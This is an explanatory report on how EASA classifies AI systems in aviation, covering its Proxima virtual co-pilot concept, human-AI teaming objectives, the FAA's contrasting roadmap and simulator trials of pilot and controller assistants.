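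When in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. EASA gives no reason for this rule, but the obvious one is that too low a level may leave out evidence needed for safety, while too high a level creates extra work for the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes the first choice of level and has a financial interest in the lower one.

A system's level can easily be in doubt. Suppose the AI suggests a radio frequency, the pilot accepts it and the system then tunes the radio. EASA notes that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically and that this does not affect its classification. But EASA also classifies the automatic implementation of a decision taken by the end user as Level 2A. The radio system fits both descriptions, so it is 2A under the rule on doubt.

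The same kind of doubt can arise for tools used on the ground. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes software that uses a language model to draft hazard scenarios from aviation incident reports. It places the software at Level 1A because experts review every output and the model takes no decisions. That is a good reason to rule out Level 2, but it does not separate 1A from 1B. An analyst who accepts or rejects a drafted scenario acts much like the pilot who accepts or changes a frequency, which EASA classes as 1B. The researchers could defend 1A by arguing that a scenario describes a danger and is not a course of action, but if that leaves room for doubt, the tool belongs at 1B.

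EASA grades possible harm separately, through the assurance level, because a system with a high AI level is not necessarily dangerous. A Level 1A display that outlines the wrong runway could contribute to a crash, whereas a Level 2B assistant that splits routine paperwork with a dispatcher might do little harm if it failed. EASA uses both grades to adjust how much an applicant has to prove.

### What the 2026 draft changed

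EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 02 had included Level 3 in its table but offered objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. The draft adds Level 3 guidance for operations in which the end user is remote or absent. It also extends the framework to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, so the guidance is no longer limited to systems that learn from data.

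The scale also has a new lowest level. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, lists four levels starting at Level 0. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls Level 0 "non-decisional information automation", in which the AI gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user and without any link to decision-making. EASA's paper attributes all four levels to Roadmap 2.0, although the roadmap published in May 2023 has only three.

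A model that sorts archived flight recordings overnight would probably be Level 0. A model that removes noise from the camera image during an approach is harder to classify. The pilots never interact with it directly, but it seems to be Level 1 because their decision to land depends on the image.

EASA has slightly renamed the other levels. Level 1 has changed from "assistance to human" to "AI augmentation and assistance", and Level 2 from "human-AI teaming" to "human-AI cooperation or collaboration". The new Level 2 name makes it clearer that a 2A system need not behave like a teammate.

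### The objection that automation changes the work

One objection from research on function allocation applies to every version of the scale. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the principle of the Fitts list. Dekker and Woods thought it more urgent to ask how to make people and machines get along.

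Unlike a Fitts list, EASA's scale makes no claim about whether a human or a machine performs a task better, but it does start from tasks that one or the other performs. In Issue 02, each task should be discrete and complete, and applicants can allocate it to the end user or to the AI, but not to both. Airline crews don't divide all their work this way. In a cross-check, both pilots attend to the same flight path, and the safety benefit comes from the overlap.

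The runway outline shows that the scale can miss changes in how pilots work. At Level 1A the pilots keep every task and all the authority. But pilots who see a bright outline on every approach may come to look at the display first and search the cloud less. They might then notice a vehicle on the runway later than they do now, or lose some practice at picking out a runway in poor visibility. Simulator trials would be needed to find out whether this happens, because it can't be inferred from the level.

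Later critics have added that such scales are largely descriptive. A scale can describe a pilot supervising while a machine acts, but it gives no reason to choose that arrangement over another.

Regulators nevertheless have good reasons to want a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of AI agents that organisations build in-house, traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It cites the levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice in safety-critical fields. Like EASA, it ties higher autonomy to stricter controls.

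EASA's answer to the objection is that the AI level has a modest purpose. In Issue 02, the agency wrote that the classification merely gives all aviation domains a generic and consistent reference, and that it helps determine which objectives apply to a system and how strictly. Applicants have to work out how a pilot and a machine should divide a landing through the human factors objectives, rather than reading it off the scale, with end-user representatives taking part in planning, design and testing. Applicants also have to describe how people will work with the system in normal operation and when it is not performing as expected.

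The agency has since moved closer to Dekker and Woods's view. In its 2026 conference paper, it wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

EASA uses the levels to choose which objectives apply to a system, so they don't have to explain how pilots work. But a system's level influences which questions an applicant has to answer. Although EASA developed its guidance on teaming for Level 2, a Level 1 system can also change what two pilots look at and what they tell each other. An applicant could classify such a system correctly and still pay too little attention to that change.

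TCAS contains no machine learning, but it is a good test of the levels. On the aircraft that collided at Überlingen, it only advised the crew, so a learned system with the same role would probably be Level 1B, with full authority for the crew. Under the priority rule adopted after the collision, the pilots still fly the aircraft, but the procedure has largely made the decision for them. An applicant for a system like this would have to explain in the description of operations how authority is actually divided, because the level would not show it.

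## Proxima, the virtual co-pilot in EASA's guidance

When EASA wrote its guidance for Level 2, at which a machine carries out decisions alongside a person, manufacturers had mostly proposed Level 1 systems, and EASA knew of no convincing Level 2 system outside research. The AI task force of its Scientific Committee therefore invented Proxima, an imaginary co-pilot for a large airliner flown by a single pilot. The four pages on Proxima in Issue 02 of the concept paper describe what EASA expects Level 2B systems to do at their full potential.

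### What Proxima would do

Proxima would take on work in each of the areas pilots attend to, in order of priority: flying, navigating, communicating and managing the aircraft's systems. It would configure the aircraft for landing, including the landing gear, enter data into the flight management system, handle the radio, and identify and deal with failures. It would also compare its own information with what the displays show. If the displays omit something that matters for the pilot's next decision, Proxima should detect this and respond.

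Proxima would need to observe the pilot closely. EASA's list of possible sensors includes microphones, cameras that record gestures, gaze, pupil size and blinking, controls that measure grip strength and sweat, and receptors for brain and heart signals. From these, Proxima would estimate the pilot's workload and fatigue and detect incapacitation. EASA writes only that Proxima would then adapt its level of support. Landing the aircraft after the pilot has collapsed is a much harder problem, because Level 2B assumes a pilot who can oversee and override the machine. An applicant would have to show separately that the system can continue the flight safely without one.

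The pilot in command would have much the same role as the captain of a two-pilot crew, with extra training and somewhat less authority, since a Level 2B system makes some decisions itself. Air traffic controllers would do what they do now, except that they would know an AI might be on the radio. If what they heard made them doubt that it was working properly, they would tell the pilot.

In EASA's scenario, one pilot is flying an airliner from Paris to Frankfurt and has descended to 10,000 feet. The automated flight control system fails, the autopilot disconnects, and the pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand. EASA wanted the scenario to keep the pilot busy flying. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and depending on what it detects, it starts a conversation, operates aircraft systems or calls the controller. On today's flight deck, the pilot monitoring does most of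 this.

The use case is an unfinished sketch. EASA has Proxima monitoring "the still functioning AP" (autopilot) after the autopilot has disconnected. The expected benefit, less workload or help in understanding a radio frequency over poor audio, repeats word for word the benefit EASA gives for its Level 1B radio assistant. EASA also does not assess what happens if Proxima fails during an approach after the pilot has already lost the autopilot. The sketch helps explain EASA's vocabulary, but it is not evidence that anyone could build or certify such a system.

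### Cooperation and collaboration

Extending the landing gear can be part of either kind of teamwork. A Level 2A assistant works toward the pilot's goal, extending the gear when the pilot decides to, in a sequence its designers set in advance, and reporting each step. EASA calls this a directive approach and expects the system to give informative feedback, but not to converse with the pilot or share an understanding of the situation.

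In a Level 2B design, the pilot and the system work towards a shared goal, such as a stable approach. The system might detect that the aircraft is too fast, propose extending the gear early to add drag, and take over the radio while the pilot considers the proposal. EASA treats communication as essential at this level because neither side can adjust its plan without information from the other.

EASA places Proxima at Level 2B because it shares goals and tasks with the pilot, uses natural language, makes and carries out decisions that the pilot can override, and adjusts the division of tasks in real time. Only the last of these clearly rules out Level 2A. A Level 2A system could also respond to spoken orders, and its pilot can override it, but its designers fix the division of tasks in advance.

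### Dividing a descent

EASA distinguishes goals, high-level tasks and tasks. A goal is the purpose of the joint effort, such as managing the flight profile. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that serves the goal, such as descending the aircraft. EASA places it at the highest level at which person and machine interact. A task is one discrete, complete activity, such as setting the throttles.

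In EASA's shared descent, the AI controls the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude (the aircraft's pitch and bank) and trim, the setting that holds an attitude without constant pressure on the controls. Either may hold several tasks at once, and tasks may pass between them, but they may never both hold the same task.

Tasks divided this way still affect each other. Suppose the aircraft is slightly high and the pilot steepens the descent from three degrees to four. If thrust and drag stayed the same, the aircraft would gain about 20 knots in a minute. The AI has to reduce thrust or, if the throttles are already at idle, extend the airbrakes. Once the airbrakes are fully out, only the pilot can hold the speed, by raising the nose. A well-designed system would warn the pilot before then.

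Now suppose that the controller calls with a long change of route, and that the system develops a fault while the pilot is still talking. The tasks could move like this:

| Moment | AI-based system | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| The descent begins | Throttles, airbrakes | Attitude, trim, radio |
| The controller starts reading out a new route | Throttles, airbrakes, attitude, trim | Radio |
| The system loses its control of attitude | Throttles, airbrakes, radio | Attitude, trim |

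Each row of the table is an allocation pattern, the division of tasks between the pilot and the system at that moment. The allocation scheme is the whole set of tasks that can be reassigned between them, here the five in the table. Extending the landing gear isn't one of them, so this system couldn't do it even if the pilot asked. Designers fix the scheme at both Level 2A and Level 2B. At Level 2A they also fix the patterns, whereas at Level 2B the pilot and the system can change the pattern during operation.

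A division that changes during the flight can therefore still be Level 2A, as long as designers set the changes beforehand. EASA illustrates this with a system that manages altitude. In cruise it only monitors and adjusts speed, while in the initial climb it also controls flaps, ailerons, thrust and attitude. Ailerons bank the aircraft, so they fit awkwardly into a scheme that EASA had just limited to functions affecting altitude, which shows that a scheme's boundary is hard to draw even in a textbook example.

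The rule against shared tasks addresses a problem crews already have. On Air France flight 447, one pilot took the controls and the other took them back without saying so. Human crews guard against this with a spoken handover, "you have control" and "I have control", and a pilot and an AI would need an equally clear one.

The rule is harder to apply when the pilot intervenes, as a Level 2B pilot may at any time. If the pilot pushes the throttles forward and the system pulls them back a second later, both are doing the same task. Designers have to decide whether moving the throttles transfers the speed task to the pilot or only makes a single correction, and the system has to show the pilot which has happened. In the 737 MAX accidents, an automated function kept moving a control surface that the crews were trying to hold.

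### What the system must be able to do

EASA sets out nine human factors (HF) objectives for teaming, numbered HF-01 to HF-09. Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and with one another. EASA wrote the objectives mainly for Level 2B, and like the rest of the concept paper they aren't binding.

The system must first build a "situation representation" (HF-01). EASA defines this as collected data on the environment, the system and the end user, which the machine processes to predict the near future. The definition closely follows that of human situation awareness. For every allocation pattern, the applicant must ensure that the system receives the relevant parameters for long enough to form an accurate representation, and has the computing power to process them in time.

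The system must also strengthen the pilot's own awareness (HF-02). EASA expects a machine to monitor far more parameters than a person can, so the difficulty is choosing what to pass on. EASA asks designers to base that choice on the phase of flight, the pilot's requests and what the pilot is doing.

Under HF-03, the system must support shared awareness. EASA wants the shared picture to reflect the pilot's, and the system to change its own at the pilot's request. This works well when a sensor has given the system bad data and the pilot can see the runway. But if the pilot is wrong, the correction passes the mistake on to the system, which is the only other member of the crew. A safer design would store the pilot's correction next to the original representation and keep comparing both with new data. EASA doesn't ask for that, although its later objective on poor decisions would be hard to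 meet without it.

HF-04 brings back the cross-check, which also keeps the person checking informed. Where procedures require a cross-check of an AI decision, the system must be able to request it from the pilot early enough for the pilot to intervene. The request should use whichever of the pilot's senses is free, such as sight while the pilot is listening to the radio.

#### Proposing a better plan

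In complex but normal situations, the system must recognise when the pilot's plan is worse than an available alternative, propose the better one with reasons, and act accordingly if the pilot rejects it (HF-05). EASA is concerned about cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others.

In the late runway change that left an airliner too high, the aircraft had 22 miles left for a descent that needs about 28. If the pilot accepts the new runway and tries to lose the height with airbrakes, the system predicts that the aircraft will arrive too high and too fast. It suggests asking the controller for ten more miles, which would add roughly three minutes. EASA wants the system to express such alternatives in operational terms such as time, workload and distance. The system must also make its reasons available, and the pilot can accept or reject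 the suggestion.

HF-08 extends this to any disagreement about how to reach the shared goal. The system must be able to offer alternatives and select the information that supports them. EASA says the pilot and the system can either develop a solution together or work separately and compare results when ready. Working separately seems better for catching errors, because a system that starts from the pilot's plan is more likely to inherit its assumptions. But it takes time that a crew at 9,000 feet with 22 miles to go doesn't have.

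EASA doesn't settle what the system should do if the pilot rejects its proposal and the approach then goes badly. Repeating the proposal adds to a busy pilot's workload, but a system that stays silent is useless as a monitor. The pilots' federation IFALPA has a method for human crews that would also work here, in which the two pilots agree beforehand on a limit and on the call that follows. The pilot could reject the longer route and set a height and speed at which the system will call for a go-around.

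#### Failures and poor decisions

In abnormal situations, the system must identify the problem, share its diagnosis, including the root cause, and propose a solution with its expected consequences (HF-06). It must also consider the pilot's arguments. On flight 447, such a system should have told the crew that the airspeeds disagreed.

Much of EASA's explanation of HF-06 concerns failures of the AI itself. The system should determine whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output, or is relying on unreliable information. EASA gives the example of a system that issues spoken clearances to aircraft and must detect that its transmitter has failed and that nobody has received them. Sometimes the AI should be switched off, and then the system must also tell the user which information will be lost. Inappropriate output from a learned model is much harder to detect than a failed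 transmitter because the model is poor at evaluating its own output, so this part of the objective probably needs a separate monitor.

HF-07, the most ambitious, requires the system to detect when the pilot makes a poor decision in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist them. EASA suggests recognising such situations from the phase of flight, the rate at which the pilot operates the controls, or stress in the voice. It also treats the pilot fairly by judging a decision only in light of the information available at the time. The system has to predict where the decision will lead, find a better option, and communicate it early enough for the pilot to act.

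False alarms could defeat this. Suppose one in a thousand time-critical decisions is poor, and the system catches nine in ten of these but wrongly flags one in a hundred good decisions. In 10,000 decisions it would raise 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly eleven in twelve alerts would be false. These figures are invented, but false alerts can outnumber true ones in any system that looks for rare mistakes. Airbus crews who lost their airspeed readings before flight 447 mostly dismissed the stall warning, and a stall is much easier to define than a bad decision. An applicant would need to measure the rate of false alerts in realistic flying and show that pilots still respond to the true ones.

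#### Changing who does what

Finally, the system must be able to change the allocation pattern itself, accept a change from the user, or both (HF-09). The pilot might assign it the radio for the rest of the flight, which EASA calls a macro adjustment, or ask it to run a single check during a radio call, a micro adjustment. The pilot and the system must both keep track of the change as it happens.

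Airlines now define the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring in their own policies. Under HF-09, EASA also expects developers of a collaborative system to define roles and tasks during design, though operators could still tailor the system. If an airline wanted its pilots always to handle the radio below 10,000 feet, the manufacturer would need to have designed the system to allow it.

The wording leaves open whether the system may change the division of tasks without asking the pilot. A system that took over the radio from an overloaded pilot might help, but one that handed attitude control back to that pilot could cause an accident like that of flight 447. It would be reasonable to let the system take on harmless tasks by itself and to require an acknowledgement before it returns any task, unless it can no longer perform that task.

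### Explanations before, during and after an action

To decide sensibly whether to accept, reject or override an AI system's proposal, a pilot needs some idea of what it is based on. Operational explainability is meant to provide this information, in less detail but sooner than engineers and accident investigators need it. EASA considers existing display rules sufficient at Level 1A and requires operational explainability from Level 1B upwards.

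Explanation begins in training, where pilots learn how the system works so that they can later interpret its behaviour without a message from it. EASA calls this latent explainability. An airline that has customised the system could also tell its pilots about the changes before the flight.

The system should inform the pilot before any action that will affect the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is extending the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. The crew should know beforehand, whether or not they have to acknowledge it, partly so that the change doesn't startle them. In general, EASA's guidance is to give information about short-term tactical steps before the action.

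During an action, the system should give strategic information with long-term effects on the operation. If Proxima were flying a diversion, for example, it could show that it had chosen the airport for its longer runway despite the higher fuel burn. EASA suggests that an explanation include the goal, the trade-offs, the contextual factors the system analysed and the sources of its data. Data sources matter in ordinary crews too, where two pilots may disagree only because they have read different weather reports.

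After an action, the system can explain it on request, or automatically to update the pilot's awareness. EASA assigns these later explanations to time-critical cases, since a pilot with seconds to act gains nothing from a lengthy justification. This is sensible, but it weakens the pilot's control, because a pilot who receives the reasons only afterwards is left with the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge called impossible. For the fastest decisions, safety then has to come from the evidence gathered before certification and from limits on what the system may do.

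The amount of detail is another trade-off, because a long explanation takes attention and a terse one may leave the pilot puzzled. EASA wants the applicant to set the level of detail according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system, and to let pilots ask for more. An experienced crew in a quiet cruise might want a full comparison of three diversion airports, but if there is smoke in the cabin, the same crew needs the name of one and how long it takes to get there.

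EASA describes explanations as one contributor to trust, but points out that a message about a malfunction won't increase the pilot's trust in the system. Explanations should tell pilots when to distrust the system, so EASA also wants users to be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them, and trained to respond when the system reports low confidence in its output.

### How far the existing cockpit rules go

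Flight deck designers already have to meet human factors requirements. The most important is CS 25.1302, which was added in 2007 by Amendment 3 to EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes. According to EASA, its first three paragraphs aim to reduce errors by making the equipment usable, and its fourth requires the design to help crews manage the errors they still make. The accompanying guidance covers controls, the presentation of information, system behaviour and error management. EASA notes that nobody can predict the probability of crew errors, a useful caution after the assumption that 737 MAX crews would respond within three seconds.

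Much of CS 25.1302 would apply to Proxima unchanged. If Proxima extends the landing gear, the pilot must be able to see that it has done so, understand why the aircraft is slowing down, and recover from any misunderstanding. EASA considers CS 25.1302 a valid initial framework for Level 1 and a basis to build on for Level 2.

But EASA wrote its guidance on CS 25.1302 for conventional automation, and it concerns whether pilots can use and understand the equipment. HF-07 instead requires the equipment to assess the pilots. CS 25.1302 also does not cover reassigning tasks in flight by negotiation. Even a perfectly readable display would not show whether its advice is good.

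In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan also argues that AI is developing too quickly for requirements to emerge as they did for earlier cockpits, from decades of pilots' experience, incidents and research. He recalls that electronic "glass" cockpits at first led to a spate of accidents in which automation played a part. Jets of that generation still ended up with a much lower fatal accident rate than their predecessors, so the precedent is a reason to be careful during the transition, not to avoid the technology.

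In air traffic control, EU regulation 2017/373 covers controllers' stress, fatigue and rosters, but EASA found no requirement in it to consider human factors when designing equipment. A manufacturer of an AI assistant for controllers therefore has no equivalent of CS 25.1302 to build on and has to use non-binding methods from European research programmes.

### Tool or teammate

The strongest objection to Proxima is to the idea of a machine as a colleague. The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released on 24 July 2024 according to The Air Current, has seven guiding principles. One is "Avoid Personification", which reads, "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human."

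One of the FAA's two reasons concerns responsibility. When a machine takes over work that people used to do, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, who must state what the humans and the machine each have to do. Calling the machine a colleague suggests that it can itself be responsible, which the FAA insists it can't be. The designer and maintainer are accountable, unless the law assigns that responsibility elsewhere.

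The other reason is that pilots who think of a system as a person may expect it to fail as a person does. To use automation safely, they need to know its modes, normal operation and malfunctions. A confused human co-pilot usually sounds confused, but a speech system can give a wrong altitude as calmly as a right one.

In its roadmap, the FAA concludes that AI cannot be a co-pilot or part of crew resource management, the methods by which crews communicate and share work. AI may perform autopilot functions, hold some control authority and affect how pilots do their jobs. The trade publisher Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* took its title from this passage. FAA (2024) briefing slides from that autumn repeat the principle. The roadmap is Version I of what the agency calls a living document, so the wording may change.

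EASA's virtual co-pilot, Proxima, is meant to provide crew resource management comparable to that of a human crew, which conflicts with the FAA's view of AI. The FAA writes that safety depends on pilots understanding that an AI system is not another human "with whom they can reason or negotiate", but EASA lists negotiation among Proxima's capabilities. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA expects human-AI teaming this decade, while the FAA declined to speculate about timing.

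Researchers have also argued that AI is "just more automation" supporting a human operator, which would mean that existing methods need to be extended, not replaced. The FAA likewise wants designers to treat problems between people and automation as human factors issues unless AI adds new risks. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* limits this argument to systems up to Level 2A, which carry out tasks on the pilot's terms, much as an autopilot does. A Level 2B system can take the initiative and negotiate, and today's cockpits contain nothing like that. Kirwan himself uses the language of teaming, but he warns that conversational systems can feel like people although they have no understanding, mind or thought.

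EASA published its position four months before the FAA roadmap, so it was not responding to the FAA. In announcing Issue 02, EASA (2024) called human-AI teaming "groundbreaking", but the paper shows some of the same caution as the FAA's. EASA uses "situation awareness" only for people and "situation representation" for the machine, expressly to avoid personifying AI. It also warns that a human-like conversational style can give users too much confidence in a system, and asks designers to ensure that the system provides information on its capabilities and limitations.

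EASA doesn't keep to its own terms. It retains "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, and under HF-03 it still refers to the machine's "individual situation awareness". It also writes that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates". However, its June 2026 draft dropped the word "teaming" from the name of Level 2.

The two agencies also assign accountability differently. If the speed control in the shared descent lets the aircraft overspeed, the company that designed it is accountable under the FAA's principle, while EASA holds that the end user remains accountable for a Level 2 operation. Both can be true, because a manufacturer can answer for a defective product and a pilot for the conduct of the flight. But a pilot who has agreed to leave the throttles alone has less control over the outcome than that accountability suggests. The case for holding the pilot accountable depends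 on whether the warning came in time for the pilot to raise the nose.

For Level 2A, nothing is lost by treating AI as a tool, since the pilot directs the system and needs only feedback and a way to stop it. For Level 2B, EASA's objectives list what a system must do before a pilot can safely hand it a task in mid-flight, and the FAA's principles do not. Most of those objectives would still apply without the word "teammate". For example, a screen with no name or voice could show a longer route, the minutes it would add and a button to decline it. EASA also discusses a fixed command syntax, like that of air traffic control radio, as an alternative to free conversation. It makes errors easier to spot but requires pilots to memorise the commands.

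Researchers could test whether a name and a conversational voice make pilots less likely to catch a system's errors. They could give two groups of pilots the same system with the same faults, presented to one group as a talking co-pilot and to the other as a plain display, and count the faults each group catches.

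## Prototype AI assistants tested with pilots and controllers

Proxima is imaginary, but researchers have built simpler assistants and tested them in simulators with professional pilots and controllers. Three of these come from HAIKU, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025. Its 15 partners developed six assistants and had completed a first round of tests on all of them by February 2024, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 1* in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The three that work most closely with a pilot or controller are still at an early design stage. One guides a startled pilot, another suggests airports for a diversion, and the third puts landings and take-offs in order.

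### FOCUS: help for a startled pilot

A sudden event such as a lightning strike can impair a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, as Kirwan notes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. A pilot flying alone has nobody to take over during that time. HAIKU's FOCUS assistant is meant to calm the pilot by brightening and dimming the cockpit lights in a ten-second cycle that the pilot can breathe in time with. A wristband also vibrates 60 times a minute, like a slow heartbeat.

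FOCUS also tracks where the pilot is looking. It gives each flight parameter a score that drops while the pilot ignores that reading. The score also depends on how important the parameter is and how fast it is changing. When the score gets too low, a coloured box appears around the reading, and the box turns into a red warning if the score keeps dropping. The box should disappear once the pilot looks at it. Since FOCUS only points to information, it would probably be Level 1 on EASA's scale.

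In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues describe a first trial of an assistant that uses lights, a wristband and displays to support startled pilots. Five professional pilots each flew an A320 simulator alone after about 20 minutes of training. In the simulation, lightning struck on final approach and disconnected the automation. Three pilots also flew a take-off in which the cargo shifted, but the other two ran out of time. No pilot flew without the assistant for comparison. The machine-learning module meant to detect startle and trigger the support did not exist yet, so the experimenters switched the support on themselves and the trial did not test the detection.

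The pilots liked the boxes best, rating this part of the system 3.85 out of 5 on average. One had missed a change in speed and appreciated the prompt. Another thought he would have checked the same readings without the boxes, but that they saved him time.

Most of the other functions did not help. Pilots struggled to think about their breathing while dealing with the failed automation, and nobody noticed the wristband during the flights. None of the pilots found the heart-rate display useful. It was on a side screen that also showed what the assistant was doing and why, and four of the five never looked at that screen during the exercises. The gaze tracker also repeatedly failed to register when pilots looked at their heading or their alignment with the runway, so the boxes for them stayed red. Pilots who had skipped several instruments saw so many boxes that they no longer knew where to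 look first. Overall, the pilots were unsure whether FOCUS reduced the effects of startle.

Since the pilots had no attention to spare for explanations, Duchevet and colleagues suggest that pilots could learn how the assistant works in training, as EASA also envisages, and by reviewing its output after a flight. The researchers also think it would be dangerous to build trust only in training and then depend on that trust when something goes wrong.

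For a second trial with 12 pilots, the designers added spoken prompts such as "vertical speed!" to back up the boxes. Kirwan writes that the two trials showed FOCUS helping startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly. But the team was still analysing the second trial then, and the first had no flights without FOCUS for comparison, so it could show only that pilots felt helped.

### COMBI and ISA: a diversion and a runway queue

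COMBI helps a two-pilot crew choose an airport when bad weather keeps them from reaching both their destination and their planned alternate. The crew has to weigh remaining fuel, runway length, the airline's contracts for maintenance and ground handling, and how passengers will travel on. According to Kirwan, this takes 12 to 15 minutes. COMBI calculates up to three suitable airports in under a minute, shows which factors counted most, and lets the pilots change the priorities. Twelve pilots tried it in a simulator.

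The longer time covers the whole decision, while the shorter one covers only the machine's calculation, after which the crew still has to read the proposals, check them and agree. Kirwan expects COMBI to save at least ten minutes. This is plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to time complete decisions with and without COMBI and have experienced crews judge the airports chosen.

Kirwan places COMBI at Level 2A or 2B because the pilots can negotiate with it. Under EASA's 2024 definitions, COMBI looks more like Level 1B, because it proposes airports and leaves both the choice and the flying to the crew.

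The third assistant, ISA, helps a tower controller at an airport with a single runway. Its neural network predicts landing times from a database of tens of thousands of landings, and ISA numbers the aircraft in the order they should use the runway. If an arriving aircraft is flying faster than expected and there is no longer room for a departure ahead of it, ISA moves the arrival up and gives the reason in one line. ISA is Level 2A because it puts the new order into effect if the controller does nothing for a short time.

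Controllers tested ISA in a tower simulator in Madrid. They found the one-line explanation sufficient and said they would use ISA mainly when they were busy, partly so that their own skills wouldn't fade. Kirwan reports these opinions but no measurements of traffic flow or errors. The controllers' preference exposes a weakness in the design, because busy controllers are the most likely to overlook a change in the order, and ISA treats an overlooked change as accepted. A useful trial would include a few bad sequences during heavy traffic and count how many took effect.

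### Trials that compared conditions

Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed a range of assistants in *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, and the table draws on three trials from that review. Causse and Imbert both worked on FOCUS.

| Assistant | Participants and conditions | Performance | Workload and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARVIS suggests a go-around when an approach drifts outside its limits | 7 professional pilots in an A320 simulator, with and without HARVIS | More accurate and timely go-around decisions | High trust, especially when HARVIS gave its reasons; no significant drop in workload |
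| FETA gives a spoken reminder such as "check speed" when a pilot neglects an instrument | 5 professional pilots in an A320 simulator, on easier and harder landings | More attention to the instruments; slightly worse speed control on easier landings, a tendency to better heading control on harder ones | Slightly higher workload on easier landings |
| AdaptiveCoPilot uses a language model to adapt preflight guidance to the pilot's measured mental workload | 8 licensed pilots in virtual reality, with adaptive guidance, a baseline and randomised feedback | Faster completion of tasks | More time in the mental states rated best for memory and perception |

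The HARVIS trial gives the clearest evidence that an assistant can improve a pilot's decisions. HARVIS only makes a suggestion, so it would be Level 1B. The trial had seven pilots, so it could easily have missed a modest fall in workload. Causse and colleagues think pilots may have used the attention they saved to keep a broader view of the flight, and warn that pilots may become complacent. In a separate study, another version of HARVIS proposed new routes in flight, and pilots reported that it sometimes raised their workload by showing too much data.

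FETA compared each pilot's gaze with recordings of 16 experienced pilots. A pilot who departs from the usual pattern isn't necessarily making a mistake, so some of FETA's reminders were unnecessary. Spoken reminders can also clash with radio calls. Schwerd and Schulte later built a system that also checked the flight parameters before alerting the pilot. It gave far fewer unnecessary alerts and still caught real lapses. A similar check might have prevented some of the red boxes shown to the FOCUS pilots.

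AdaptiveCoPilot had the best comparison of the three, because comparing against randomised feedback shows whether pilots benefit from guidance that fits their state of mind or simply from more guidance. But the tasks were preflight procedures, where a pilot has time to stop and think.

These trials don't show how much an assistant should explain, since explanations raised trust in HARVIS but the FOCUS pilots had no time for them. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, 21 commercial pilots tried AIR-DA, an assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, in a larger study in autumn 2025 to find out how much pilots need to know about its AI.

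### Air traffic controllers

The CODA project built an assistant for controllers who handle aircraft in cruise. It estimates the controller's workload, stress, vigilance and fatigue from brain activity, skin conductance and pulse, and combines these with the amount of traffic to choose one of three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it acts and notifies the controller, who can veto the action. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) restricts it to non-critical tasks, so the controller alone keeps aircraft apart.

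CODA resembles EASA's Level 2B because the division of tasks changes during operation, but Veyrié and colleagues caution against regarding it as a mature Level 2B system. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, places CODA at technology readiness level 2 of 9.

Controllers tried CODA in a simulator run by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The project's announcement of its final results reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, but doesn't give their size. It separately lists controllers' positive opinions on situation awareness, attention and the division of tasks.

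The improvements need careful reading because CODA uses signals from the controller's body both to decide when to help and to score how well human and machine work together. Stress readings high enough to trigger help will often fall even without it. Only a comparison with controllers who reached the same readings but got no help could show how much of the drop the help caused. Lower stress also doesn't show that controllers noticed more conflicts between aircraft.

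Two papers from the project, which share Veyrié and Christophe Hurter as authors, differ in how strongly they state the results. Causse and colleagues write that the simulations demonstrated that such automation can balance workload and sustain trust. Veyrié and colleagues call the same validation preliminary and describe the expected benefit as one of design, not a demonstrated gain in capacity. Their more cautious account is much better suited to a project at the second step of nine.

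British researchers at Project Bluebird tested whether a machine can control traffic at all. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a test adapted from the five-month basic course that NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, gives its trainees. A program directs simulated traffic in three unseen 30-minute exercises while an instructor grades its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. To pass, it has to be satisfactory in every area. To check that instructors grade consistently, the researchers had at least seven of them independently mark 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by programs.

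This standard is much tougher than a questionnaire, but it tests the machine alone. The researchers left out two of the course's six areas, radio communication and human factors, which matter most for working with a person. Neither of their two programs uses a learned model. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that keep aircraft apart.

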